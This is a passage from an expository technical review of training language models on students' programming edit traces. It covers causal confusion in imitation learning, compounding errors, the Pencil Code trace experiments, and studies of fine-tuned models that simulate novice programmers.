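If a model's input doesn't include the cause of an edit, such as a value the programmer read in a debugger, the model will predict the edit from whatever else correlates with it.

Models can make this mistake even when the cause is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking. A model trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

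To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained models to play simple games from demonstrations, with or without a display of the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower in play. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and co-workers, in which a model given the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

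Edit traces can mislead a model in similar ways. Programmers usually delete their diagnostic prints once they have found the fault, so in a log the deletion often accompanies a correct repair. A model could learn to associate deleting prints with being finished without learning to interpret the printed output, which it cannot learn to do if the log omits that output. Traces also contain the writer's previous edits by design. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common false cause when a model imitates from a history. A model trained on edits might keep changing the same line because people often do, and miss a test result that should have led it to change a different one.

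A lower loss on held-out traces doesn't establish that a model has learned why people made their edits. Testing that requires having the model work on programs by itself, where the outcomes depend on its own actions.

Adding some of the missing causes to the log seems to help. Koutcheme and colleagues compared models that saw the grader's feedback with models that saw only the students' earlier code. They scored each model by how closely the grades of its programs matched those of the students' real programs, where 1 is a perfect match. Feedback raised the score from 0.763 to 0.782 for the smaller model and from 0.785 to 0.793 for the larger one. The gains are small, but the models that saw only code did slightly worse even though they had room for more of the student's earlier attempts.

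### Errors that compound

During training, the model always predicts the next step from a history that a person produced. When it works on its own, it predicts from its own earlier steps. An early mistake can lead to a program unlike any in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a model errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's histories, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then the model's total cost over T steps of its own can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε.

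To see where the square comes from, suppose a model gets everything wrong after its first mistake. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, it makes about 2 mistakes on average, while a model that always recovers at once makes 0.2. With 40 steps, the averages are about 7.2 and 0.4. Doubling the length more than triples the mistakes of the model that never recovers, because it is more likely to go wrong at some point and has more steps left when it does.

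If the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with at most u in added loss, and the model's error rate is also ε on the histories it produces itself, the extra loss is at most uTε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger to get a low error rate on those histories. The model works on the task, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and retrains the model. For coding, this would mean paying programmers to repair the model's own broken programs.

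Edit traces have an advantage over finished code here, because they contain broken programs and what people did next. But these are the programs that people broke. A survey of robot learning, *Physical AI* (2026), lists the same limitation for imitation in general: demonstrations don't cover the unfamiliar states that a model's own errors produce. (The section "Whether models reproduce students' trial and error" gives measurements of how student models drift over several steps.)

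Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a model trained with the log loss used above can avoid the quadratic bound. The result assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

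Neither condition fits students very well. Students with the same history often do different things, and a model that reads only the log cannot exactly match the choices of a person who was also looking at a debugger. Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no setting of the weights matches the demonstrator, any objective of the next-token type has a worst case in which its error, relative to the best available model, grows at least in proportion to sequence length.

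Language models also seem to get worse after seeing their own errors, apparently because the errors affect their estimate of who is writing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and asked them to keep a running total, adding the number for one word each turn. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Sinha and colleagues think that models trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

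Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. It may also help that they don't see their earlier reasoning, since hiding the history from ordinary models helped too. The difficulty of each step probably matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family had no trouble keeping a count that only went up by one each turn.

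### Changing what the model inherits

Developers can change what a model takes from a set of traces without collecting new ones. They have five main levers.

Loss masking sets mₜ to 0 for the steps that the model should not learn to produce. The model would still receive the wrong divisor in state 2 as input, but it would be trained to predict only the repair that followed. Choosing which steps to mask is difficult. If a developer left unmasked only the edits that raised the number of passed tests, the model would learn to make the wrong edit to the divisor, and the mask would cover state 3, which repaired both faulty lines. Masked mistakes also stay in the context, so the model can still infer from them that a novice is writing.

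Selecting traces removes some people's work, or some of their steps. Koutcheme and colleagues dropped submissions that didn't compile, so their models had no syntax errors to learn from. They also dropped traces in which the student never passed a test. Selecting by skill is harder because someone has to measure skill first. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a model that estimates demonstrators' expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. When their true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its errors were below 0.004. When all the levels were between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks. The model tended to rate poor demonstrations too highly, though a later stage of training corrected many of these ratings. A beginners' programming class could be similar, with few strong examples to compare the weak ones against.

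Conditioning on skill keeps all the traces but labels them. The Codex researchers suggested labeling training code by quality and then prompting the model for high-quality code. The chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) similarly receives both players' ratings before the moves. Developers can also have the model learn a vector for each student, as Ross and colleagues did with the Pencil Code traces, and then use a strong student's vector.

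In the invented case, a perfectly reliable "expert" label would cut random tweaks from 57 to 5 percent. Real labels are less reliable. If novices wrote 10 percent of the traces labelled "expert", a single random tweak would lower the probability that a trace came from an expert from 0.90 to 0.39, and the model would soon be imitating novices again. The real error rate may be higher than 10 percent, since Vessey's two ways of classifying programmers gave different results for 6 of 16 people.

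In preference training, what a model learns depends on which answer is marked as preferred. Koutcheme and colleagues wanted a model that imitates students realistically, so they marked the student's real next submission as preferred and the first later submission with a different grade as rejected. In the averaging example, after state 1, the preferred answer would be state 2, with its wrong divisor, and the rejected answer would be state 4, the correct function. This training made the models less likely to solve the exercise before the student had. A company that wanted a model to program well could use the same pairs with the labels swapped.

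Reinforcement learning on test results doesn't use human edits as a target. It weakens inherited mistakes if they lead to failure. But random tweaking often succeeds eventually, and then the reward strengthens it too, unless a length penalty outweighs the reward. This training can also only strengthen what the model tries, so if diagnostic prints were rare in the traces, the model may seldom use them, and they will rarely be reinforced.

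The reward doesn't have to favour correct programs. Koutcheme and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, giving the model 2 points for a program with the same structure as the student's next submission and 1 point for one with a different structure but the same grade. When the student's next submission was wrong, the model earned 2 points for copying it and none for solving the exercise.

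## What 3.8 million student traces taught that finished programs did not

Ross and colleagues tested what a model gains from edit traces by training one copy on the traces and another on only the final program from each trace, then comparing the two. The traces came from logs of Pencil Code, a free website where students, many of them children, learn to program. They published the first version of their paper in October 2025 and later revised it for a conference on AI in education.

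### The Pencil Code logs

Students on Pencil Code mostly write small creative programs. Many draw pictures by steering a "turtle" that leaves a line, and others make music or interactive stories. They can snap blocks together or type code in languages such as CoffeeScript and JavaScript. Each time a student runs a program, the browser sends the code and its title to the site's server. Ross and colleagues took the requests sent from 2015 to 2024 and grouped runs with the same username and title into 3.8 million traces. These came from 1.3 million usernames, or just under three traces per username.

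A trace contains a scrambled user ID, a title, and the code and time of each run. The paper's term for these is "reasoning traces", but they don't include the student's reasons or what appeared on the screen. Koutcheme and colleagues point out that a model trained this way gets no information about how the learning environment responded to the code. If a student corrects the name of a colour, the trace includes the correction but not the error message that prompted it.

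The researchers treat a program's title as the student's goal. This works for a title like `snowman` but less well for `untitled` or `myprogram`. In traces titled `first`, students often seemed to start from the site's default program and switch to something else partway through. The last program in a trace is the last one the student ran, so it may not work. Unlike most collections of agent trajectories, this dataset therefore includes traces from students who gave up.

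Other researchers can apply for the data, but Pencil Code's dataset page, *PencilCode Program Traces*, limits it to non-commercial research, so a company could not use it to train a commercial coding model. Ross and colleagues removed names, web addresses and some other text before releasing the data, so the public version differs slightly from the one used in the experiments.

### Three kinds of training data

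The main experiments start from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Ross and colleagues continued its training on three forms of the data. The trace model learned from whole traces, and the "last" model learned only from the final program in each trace. The synthetic model learned from artificial traces, similar to LintSeq's, that reach the same final programs through small additions. Comparing the trace and synthetic models helps show whether a model benefits from seeing any program grow step by step or needs to see what people really did, including their mistakes.

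Traces also contain much more text than final programs, so the trace model could do better just because it trained on more text. To check this, the researchers cut the trace and synthetic datasets down to the same number of tokens as the last-program dataset and trained two more models. This is a demanding test for traces, because many of the tokens in the smaller trace dataset belong to half-finished programs.

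Every training example begins with a list of 768 numbers, called the student embedding, that represents the student. The model learns these numbers together with its other weights, adjusting them to better predict that student's code. After training, a researcher can give the model a student ID and a title to generate what that student might write.

The researchers kept 2 percent of the students and 2 percent of the titles out of training, which let them test the models on new students, new titles, or both. Even when the training data includes both a test student and a test title, it doesn't include that student's work under that title.

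### How close the final programs came

To compare a generated program with the student's real one, Ross and colleagues used BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It counts how many of the generated program's tokens also occur in the real one, then does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. Scores range from 0 to 1, with a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose a student wrote this:

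```coffeescript
pen red
fd 100
rt 90
```

The turtle draws a red line 100 units long and turns right by 90 degrees. If the model writes `pen blue` and gets the rest right, it matches 5 of 6 single tokens, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four. These shares average about 0.57. If the model instead keeps the red pen but misspells `rt` as `rx`, the counts and score are the same, even though the first program draws a blue line and the second crashes. BLEU is a reasonable measure of resemblance to a student's program, but it doesn't measure whether a program works.

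For students and titles that were both in GPT-2's training data, the trace model's final programs were about as close to the real ones as the last model's, and closer than the synthetic model's. They were also more varied, as measured by generating several programs for the same student and title and computing BLEU between them, where a lower score means more variety. Random noise would not explain this result, because it would also have made the programs less like the real ones. The results held when the models trained on equal numbers of tokens.

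The researchers repeated part of the comparison with OLMo-2, a newer model with a billion weights. These are its BLEU scores:

| Test set | Last programs only | Traces, same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seen student, seen title | 0.262 ± 0.013 | 0.284 ± 0.013 |
| Unseen student, seen title | 0.246 ± 0.013 | 0.276 ± 0.013 |
| Seen student, unseen title | 0.042 ± 0.005 | 0.059 ± 0.006 |

The trace model is slightly ahead in every row. If the margins are standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, and the two scores in each row are independent, the first row's gap of 0.022 is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap for unseen titles is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. All three rows compare the same pair of models, so they are not independent evidence.

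Small differences in BLEU can be hard to interpret even when they aren't due to chance. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared BLEU and five similar measures with software developers' ratings of generated code. For one-line Python programs, none of the measures reliably predicted which of two models the developers would prefer when the scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. For a set of very uniform programs describing cards in a computer game, a 2-point difference was enough. The gap in the first row is 2.2 points. However, the developers rated how helpful the code was, while the aim here is to resemble a particular student, which BLEU measures more directly.

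So training on traces did not make the final programs worse, even with the amount of text held equal, and may have made them slightly better. Ross and colleagues suggest that the advantage grows with model size. That is possible, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the OLMo-2 test used fewer titles and samples.

The title affected scores far more than the kind of training data did. The OLMo-2 trace model's score fell from 0.284 to 0.059 on unseen titles but hardly changed on unseen students. The last model's score fell just as steeply on unseen titles. The GPT-2 models also did poorly on new titles, except where the title described the program, as in `spike function`. These models had mostly learned what final programs students usually write under a given title. Training on the process did not give them a general ability to work out what a new assignment requires.

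### Predicting when students backtrack

The last model can't generate a process, so the comparison of students' edits is between real and synthetic traces. Ross and colleagues looked mainly at the goal backtracking ratio, the share of a student's edits that increase the edit distance to the final program. Edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. In the averaging example from the first section, one of the three edits moves away from the final function, so the ratio is one third.

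The trace model tended to generate more backtracking where the students' real traces had more. The match was closer for titles that were common in the training data and slightly weaker for students the model had never seen. The synthetic model matched the students well only in the number of small additions, the only kind of edit in its training data.

The trace model has therefore learned something about when students take detours. However, the researchers measured the match by correlation, which reflects whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A model that backtracked half as often as the students on every assignment could still have a perfect correlation. The model could also match the students fairly well just by learning which assignments cause trouble. Since the match was only slightly weaker for unseen students, the title probably accounts for much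 of it.

Another problem with treating backtracking as a sign of confusion is that the calculation uses the student's final program as the goal, which may not be what they had in mind at the start. A student who begins a snowman and then decides to draw a house will appear to have backtracked. Such changes of plan are probably common on a site for creative projects. Good debugging can also count as backtracking. If a programmer adds a print statement to find a fault and later deletes it, adding it counts as a step away from the goal because the line is not in the final program.

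### What the model's internal numbers reveal

A model might hold information about students that isn't clear from the programs it generates. To look for such information, Ross and colleagues used probes, small models trained to predict some property from a larger model's internal numbers. They gave the trace model the beginning of a student's trace and trained probes to predict what came next, such as whether the student would backtrack, how many more attempts they would make, how much longer they would spend and whether their last program would run. For these predictions, they excluded inputs that already contained the final program, since it would have revealed some of the answers.

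A probe can sometimes score well without using the model's internal numbers, for example by always guessing the most common answer. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on shuffled data that paired each set of numbers with the wrong answer. The real probes beat the shuffled ones on every property. A second control kept the code but gave the model the wrong student's ID. Most predictions got worse, so the model was using what it had learned about individual students.

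The correct student ID helped the model predict how a student would work, but made no significant difference in predicting whether the final program would run. This was the only exception among the properties tested, and it is probably the property closest to programming skill.

The shuffled controls show that the probes find real information, but that information may be simple. For example, a three-line program under a title that usually takes fifteen lines is likely to need more attempts and more time, and a probe could learn this from the title and the length of the code. The probes would need to outperform predictions from such simple features to show that the model represents something like a student's confusion.

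The researchers also probed the student embeddings, using 2,000 students with between 20 and 200 traces each. Accounts with more than 200 traces seemed to be logins shared by whole classes. The trace model's embeddings predicted students' average behaviour better than the last model's did for every property except the year the student was active. The properties it predicted better included some that a model could learn from final programs alone, such as how often a student used the command `await`. Part of the advantage may come from quantity, since the trace model was trained on several versions of each student's programs and the last model on only one.

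For a student outside the training data, the researchers could learn a new embedding while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A single trace made the generated programs more like the student's own, and the improvement levelled off after about four. The correlation for backtracking rose only slightly, and stopped rising after two traces. The early plateau fits better with an embedding that holds a few broad traits, such as the kind of program a student likes to write and how many attempts they usually need, than with one that holds a detailed picture of how they solve problems. A detailed picture might be expected to keep improving with more traces.

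### Continuing from a broken program

In the experiment closest to debugging, Ross and colleagues started with programs that crashed, taken from the middle of traces by students outside the training data. They gave the model everything the student had written so far, along with the title, the student ID and the time of the next run, and had it generate the rest of the trace. They then checked whether the last program it generated ran.

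Besides the trace and synthetic models, they tested a more complex synthetic model. The basic synthetic traces only ever add lines, so they contain no example of anyone changing or removing faulty code. The complex version could add or delete any number of lines anywhere in the program. The researchers also varied the time between the broken program and the next run. The table gives the share of final programs that ran:

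| Time until the next run | Real traces | Synthetic traces | Complex synthetic traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 64% | 39% | 41% |
| 1 second | 60% | 39% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 45% | 40% |

This gap is much larger than the one for final programs, and it is the paper's best evidence that real traces contain something useful that synthetic ones lack. The complex synthetic model is the most informative comparison, because its failure can't be explained by an inability to delete code. Ross and colleagues think it did badly because its training data treated all lines alike, whereas students make more of their mistakes in certain places, such as function definitions. A model trained on real traces can learn these places and what people usually change there.

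The complex synthetic traces are a weak baseline because their edits are random, so deletions in them are not responses to faults. The experiment shows that real repairs are better training data than random edits, but it doesn't compare real repairs with artificial ones, in which an algorithm plants a bug and then fixes it. It also has no result for the model trained on finished programs, which had learned to write one complete program rather than continue a trace. Testing whether traces teach debugging better than finished code would require a version of that model that can attempt repairs.

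The standard for success was also low. The researchers added a line at the end of each program to print a message, ran the program in a browser without a visible window, and counted it as working if the message appeared. They ran it first as CoffeeScript and, if that failed, as JavaScript. The test did not check what the program drew or calculated, so the first version of the averaging function, which returns 2.0 instead of 4, would have passed. A model could also pass by deleting the line that caused the crash, even if that line drew half the picture. The test could also fail a correct program meant to run forever, such as an animation.

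In one example, the broken program used `babyblue`, which Pencil Code doesn't recognise as a colour. The model gets no error message, so it has to identify the problem from the code. It could do this by tracing what the program does, but it could also have learned that students usually replace `babyblue` with a more common name. The second explanation requires no understanding of why the program crashed. Testing on new students doesn't rule it out, because students working on the same assignments tend to make the same mistakes. A better test would use kinds of bugs that never occur in the training data.

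Changing the time until the next run had little effect on how often the trace model succeeded, but with a longer gap it took fewer attempts. Vessey's experts showed a similar pattern, reading for a long time before making one short repair. A person thinks during the pause, but the model only receives a later time in its input and does no extra work on the program because of it. It has learned that long pauses tend to come before fewer attempts, and it reproduces that pattern without doing whatever the student did during the pause. Ross and colleagues suggest that a tutoring system could set the time to choose between one large correction and several small ones.

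### Borrowing a strong student's embedding

The researchers also tried to improve the model's repairs by changing which student it imitated. From the students who had completed more than 20 different programs, they chose the one who backtracked least and replaced the original embedding with that student's. They changed nothing else about the model or the broken program.

With the strong student's embedding, more of the trace model's final programs ran. The embedding comes before everything else in the input, so it affects the probability of every token that follows. Training had adjusted the embedding's 768 numbers to make the strong student's edits more likely, so placing it before someone else's broken program makes the model continue more as the strong student would. Karvonen similarly improved a chess model's play by adding a "high skill" direction to its activations. In both cases, the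 model was capable of better work than it produced by default.

The new embedding did not improve the synthetic model's success rate. That makes sense if the benefit comes from how the strong student edits, since the synthetic traces contain no real edits for the embedding to reflect.

In the abstract, Ross and colleagues describe steering the model towards more correct code that stays close to the student's own style. But along with the improvement, the strong student's embedding made the final programs less similar to the ones the students went on to write, as they report in a footnote to the first version. This is probably hard to avoid, because the embedding combines everything that helped to predict one person's code, so replacing it brings in the strong student's favourite colours and commands along with any good habits. A tutor who wanted to keep a student's style and improve only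 the debugging would have to separate the two, and the experiment doesn't show that this is possible.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from skill. The broken programs came from students outside the training data. If the model had never learned embeddings for those students, some of the gain may have come from replacing an uninformative embedding with a trained one. Comparing results with embeddings from several average and several strong students would help settle this.

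The way the researchers chose the strong student raises a similar doubt, because little backtracking can mean that a student plans well, or that they pick easy projects or copy finished code from a tutorial. Like the retyped solutions in keystroke data, an example that a student copied piece by piece, running it along the way, would show almost no backtracking in the Pencil Code logs. Such a student's embedding might still help the model produce programs that run, because tutorial code usually runs.

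## Whether models reproduce students' trial and error

The models that Ross and colleagues trained on Pencil Code traces were weak at programming before that training. But a current coding model can usually solve a beginner's exercise on the first attempt, so to imitate a beginner it has to fail where the student failed and improve at about the same pace. Education researchers want simulated students like this so they can test a tutoring system before giving it to a class. Their experiments also show how much training on edit traces can change a model that already programs well.

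### Fine-tuning against prompting

*ParaStudent* (Miroyan, Niousha and colleagues, 2025) used 689,023 submissions from 5,478 students in an introductory Python course at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 and 2022. Students saw their test results after each submission and could try again. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights to predict a student's next submission from one or three earlier ones. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4.1 and an instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model to simulate a student in the course.

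The prompted models performed far better than the students they were meant to imitate. On exercises that were not in the training data, the students' submissions had an average pass rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 100 percent for GPT-4.1 and 41.6 percent for the prompted Qwen model. Neither model improved much over the course of a trace, and both changed large parts of the program between attempts. The fine-tuned model made small edits, as the students did, and its pass rate rose towards the end of the trace.

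On the same new exercises, however, the fine-tuned model's pass rate was only 6.3 percent, about half the students' own. In a separate test, the researchers had the model write a student's first, middle and last submissions. For exercises from the training data, it made syntax, runtime and logic errors in about the same proportions as students did at each stage. For new exercises, its early errors matched the students', but it still made too many errors in the last submission, when most students had finished. The model had apparently learned how beginners go wrong in general, but it had learned how they reach a solution only for exercises it had seen.

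### How far the pass rates are from real ones

In the first version of their paper, Miroyan and colleagues left out all submissions after 2022, in case students had used ChatGPT. For a 2026 revision, they switched to submissions from 2024 and 2025, when students could also get comments from an AI tutor. Chatbots may therefore have written some of the newer code, which could make that code easier for a language model to imitate.

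The revision compares real and generated pass rates by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On familiar exercises, the distance was 0.05 to 0.08 for the fine-tuned Qwen models and about 0.6 for prompted GPT-5. Fine-tuning a Llama model cut its distance from 0.138 to 0.025 on one familiar exercise and from 0.368 to 0.062 on one new exercise.

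Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) report in *INSIDE the Student's Mind* that, in the same course and years, 55 percent of students' submissions on familiar exercises failed every test, 28 percent passed every test, and 17 percent fell in between. If a model always submitted a perfect program, the distance between its pass rates and the students' would be between 0.55 and 0.72, because the 55 percent would have to move all the way from 0 to 1 and the 17 percent part of the way. GPT-5's distance of 0.60 in their experiments is therefore about what it would get by solving every exercise on the first try.

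The model with ordinary fine-tuning failed every test 43 percent of the time and passed every test 40 percent of the time. Compared with the students' submissions, 12 percent of the model's had shifted from failing every test to passing every test, which accounts for most of its distance of 0.14 to 0.15 from the students. The model kept some of its tendency to produce correct answers after the training.

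Niousha and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a student's supposed thoughts before the code. These are their distances for GPT-5 and for one of the Qwen models:

| Model | Familiar exercises | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on student code | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on thoughts and code | 0.05 | 0.04 |

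Oddly, ordinary fine-tuning did better on new exercises than on familiar ones. Niousha and colleagues think this is because students did better on the new exercises, passing every test 34 percent of the time. A model that is slightly too good looks more realistic when compared with better students, so the 0.01 figure is not evidence that the model generalises well.

A more basic weakness of the distance is that it ignores which student made which attempt. A program that ignored its input and drew pass rates at random from the students' distribution would score close to zero. The distance can therefore show that a model fails as often as a class does, but not that it fails on the same attempts as a given student.

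### Acting on a tutor's advice

The AI tutor in the newer data let Miroyan and colleagues test something closer to individual behaviour. For each sentence of the tutor's feedback, they used a language model to judge whether the next edit responded to it and, if so, whether the edit fixed the problem. They then checked whether scores from simulated edits on new exercises could separate students who had engaged more with the feedback from those who had engaged less.

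The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen student from the more engaged group gets a higher score than one from the less engaged group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the score was how often edits fixed the problem, the two fine-tuned Qwen models reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.72, while the prompted models ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5 was at the bottom of that range, probably because it repairs nearly everything the tutor mentions, whichever student it is supposed to imitate.

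The prompted models did much better when scored only on whether edits responded to the feedback, at 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for the fine-tuned models. Prompting therefore worked nearly as well as fine-tuning for predicting which students would act on the tutor's advice, though fine-tuning mattered for predicting whose repairs would work.

The judge is a source of error. On 50 sampled cases, it agreed with each of two human annotators 80 to 86 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 to 90 percent of the time. The models may also get much of their information from the history they are given, since a student whose last three repairs worked is likely to succeed at the next one.

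### Several attempts in a row

In the 2025 version of ParaStudent, the model always predicted the next submission from the student's real earlier ones, so its own mistakes never became part of its input. Koutcheme and colleagues tested their models on longer runs, using the Air Force Academy data described earlier.

The researchers turned each trace into a chat-format conversation, with the student's programs as the assistant's messages and the automatic grader's replies as the user's. They opened each conversation with an instruction telling the model that it is a first-year student learning Python. To test a model, they gave it the beginning of a real trace and let it make up to five further attempts. After each attempt, they ran the program through the real grader and added the reply to the conversation. They stopped early if the model solved the exercise or the student's own trace ended.

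Coverage is the share of the student's actual submissions for which the model also produced one. It falls below 1 when the model solves the exercise before the student does. Grade proximity measures how close the grades are on the attempts that both made:

grade proximity = 1 − |model's grade − student's grade|

Suppose a student's next five submissions earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and the model stops after three attempts that earn 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. The three attempts have grade proximities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Stopping two attempts early lowers the model's coverage but doesn't affect its grade proximity.

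The table gives the averages over all five steps. The last two columns compare steps two to five with the first step.

| Model | Coverage | Grade proximity | Change in coverage | Change in grade proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.34 | 0.55 | −0.91 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.53 | 0.69 | −0.64 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
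| Qwen3-4B, supervised training and preference stage | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

GPT-5-mini's average coverage from the second step on was at most 0.09, since coverage can't be higher than 1. Its first attempt was usually a complete solution already. The prompted models' grade proximity improved later in a trace, but only because the students caught up. Koutcheme and colleagues found that these models earned similar grades wherever in a trace they started.

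Supervised training accounts for most of the change. The grader's replies added only the small gain in grade proximity described earlier and barely changed coverage.

The preference stage lifted the 4B model's coverage from 0.92 to 0.98, but this gain may reflect how the researchers built the preference pairs more than how students work. Each pair favours the student's next submission over a later one with a different grade. A student's final submission has nothing after it, so it can appear as a rejected answer but never as a preferred one. In 1,712 of the 1,762 training traces, that final submission was a fully correct program. The pairs therefore teach the model to put off finishing, and a model that never finished would have perfect coverage. Such a model would lose only a little on grade proximity, because students often submit several programs in a row with the same grade. Koutcheme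 and colleagues didn't include a baseline that resubmits the student's previous program, which would have shown how much of the score a model can get without changing anything.

Over a full trace, the preference-trained models followed the students' average grades more closely than the other models did, including the jump near the end when many students fix several failures at once, so they had not simply learned to stall.

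All the trained models diverged from the students over the five steps, in their grades and even more in their code. Some of this is probably the compounding of errors described earlier. But even a perfect model of a student would predict an attempt five steps ahead less accurately than the next one, because the student has more chances to do something unexpected. The test traces average about 20 submissions, so a five-step run covers only about a quarter of a typical trace. It is unknown how far a simulated student would have diverged by the twentieth attempt.

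### Is the competence gone or unused?

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the pull towards correct answers as unavoidable in prompted models and calls it the "competence paradox". In the paper's account, a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its reasoning even when it plays a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner shows knowledge its assigned profile rules out.

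The problem is not confined to programming. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained simulators of individual learners in chess, English writing and mathematics, and all three kinds matched their learners better than a prompted GPT-5.4 did. In chess, the trained simulators chose the player's actual move 51 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 23 percent of the time. (A wrong prediction in chess need not be too strong a move, so this gap may not be entirely due to excess skill.)

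Fine-tuning clearly reduces the pull toward correct code. It might do this by making the model unable to write the correct program, or by selecting among behaviours the model already had. A coding model's pretraining data includes a lot of beginners' code, so a few thousand traces might be enough to make it write that kind of code by default.

The training method itself doesn't settle the matter. The Berkeley and Air Force Academy experiments used LoRA or a close variant, which leaves the original weights W fixed and adds a small adjustment:

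W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Here B and A are thin matrices that share a small dimension r, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adjustment with r = 16 contains only 128,000. Removing the adjustment restores the original model exactly, so training has erased nothing from W. But the model might be unable to use what W contains while the adjustment is in place.

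Several results favour selection. Niousha and colleagues' fine-tuned model still solved exercises too often, as one would expect if training had left its earlier ability intact and only made it less likely to show. They also trained it on only 6,911 submissions. Ross and colleagues got more working programs from their trace model by giving it a strong student's embedding, without changing any other weights.

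The low pass rate on new exercises in the first ParaStudent paper is weak evidence against the idea that the model kept its ability and learned only when to use it. If that were true, the model should have been able to finish new exercises about as often as students do. It may have lost some ability, or it may have learned that the next submission usually fails, as most did in its training data.

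Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove programming competence from a Mistral model that initially answered about 85 percent of multiple-choice Python questions correctly. They trained it towards plausible wrong answers on up to 903 questions, and at the stronger settings its accuracy on questions about the same topics fell below 50 percent. Retraining it on the correct answers to the unlearned questions restored only some of the lost accuracy.

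Song and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than completely erased. However, a model that had lost the knowledge could also have relearned it from those answers. A fairer test would retrain the model on correct answers for only some topics, then ask it about the others. If accuracy recovered on those other topics too, the knowledge must still have been there.

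The same idea would work for simulated students. A researcher could fine-tune a model on student traces, train it briefly on correct solutions to one kind of exercise, and see whether it also recovered on the other kinds. A simpler test would be to ask the fine-tuned model to solve new exercises as well as it can, rather than as a student would. Success would show that the ability had survived, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model might still have the ability and be unable to stop imitating students.

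Repeated sampling could help with that case. If a model solves an exercise with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Two models could both pass 6 percent of the time, one because it has a 6 percent chance on every exercise and the other because it always solves 6 percent of the exercises and never solves the rest. After 50 attempts at each exercise, the first would have solved about 95 percent of them and the second still only 6 percent. The first model can write the solutions but seldom does. The second model has lost an ability only if the original model could solve the exercises that the second now fails, which would have to be checked.

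Koutcheme and colleagues scored their models only as students, so their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Selection seems more likely for most of what these papers report, given how little data they needed and how often the models' old competence reappears. If that is right, the trial and error in these models has a different cause from a student's. A student changes the divisor because they don't see what is wrong with the loop, while the model may change it because students usually do, even though it could have repaired the loop at once under another prompt.

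### The same grade for different reasons

The grades used in these studies don't distinguish such cases. In the averaging example, the student's second attempt, with the wrong divisor, and the third, with the repaired loop, each passed one of the two tests. A simulated student that went straight from the first version to the third would get a perfect grade proximity of 1 for its second attempt, even though it made a correct repair where the real student made a new mistake. Measures of code similarity would show some difference between the two attempts, but not the reason for it.

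Niousha and colleagues tried to model the reasons directly. They gave GPT-5 each student's earlier code, the tutor's feedback and the student's next submission, and had it write what the student might have been thinking. They then trained smaller models to write such thoughts before the code. This brought the models' pass rates on familiar exercises closer to the students', as the table above shows. This may be because a hesitant or mistaken thought commits the model to a mistaken edit before it starts on the code.

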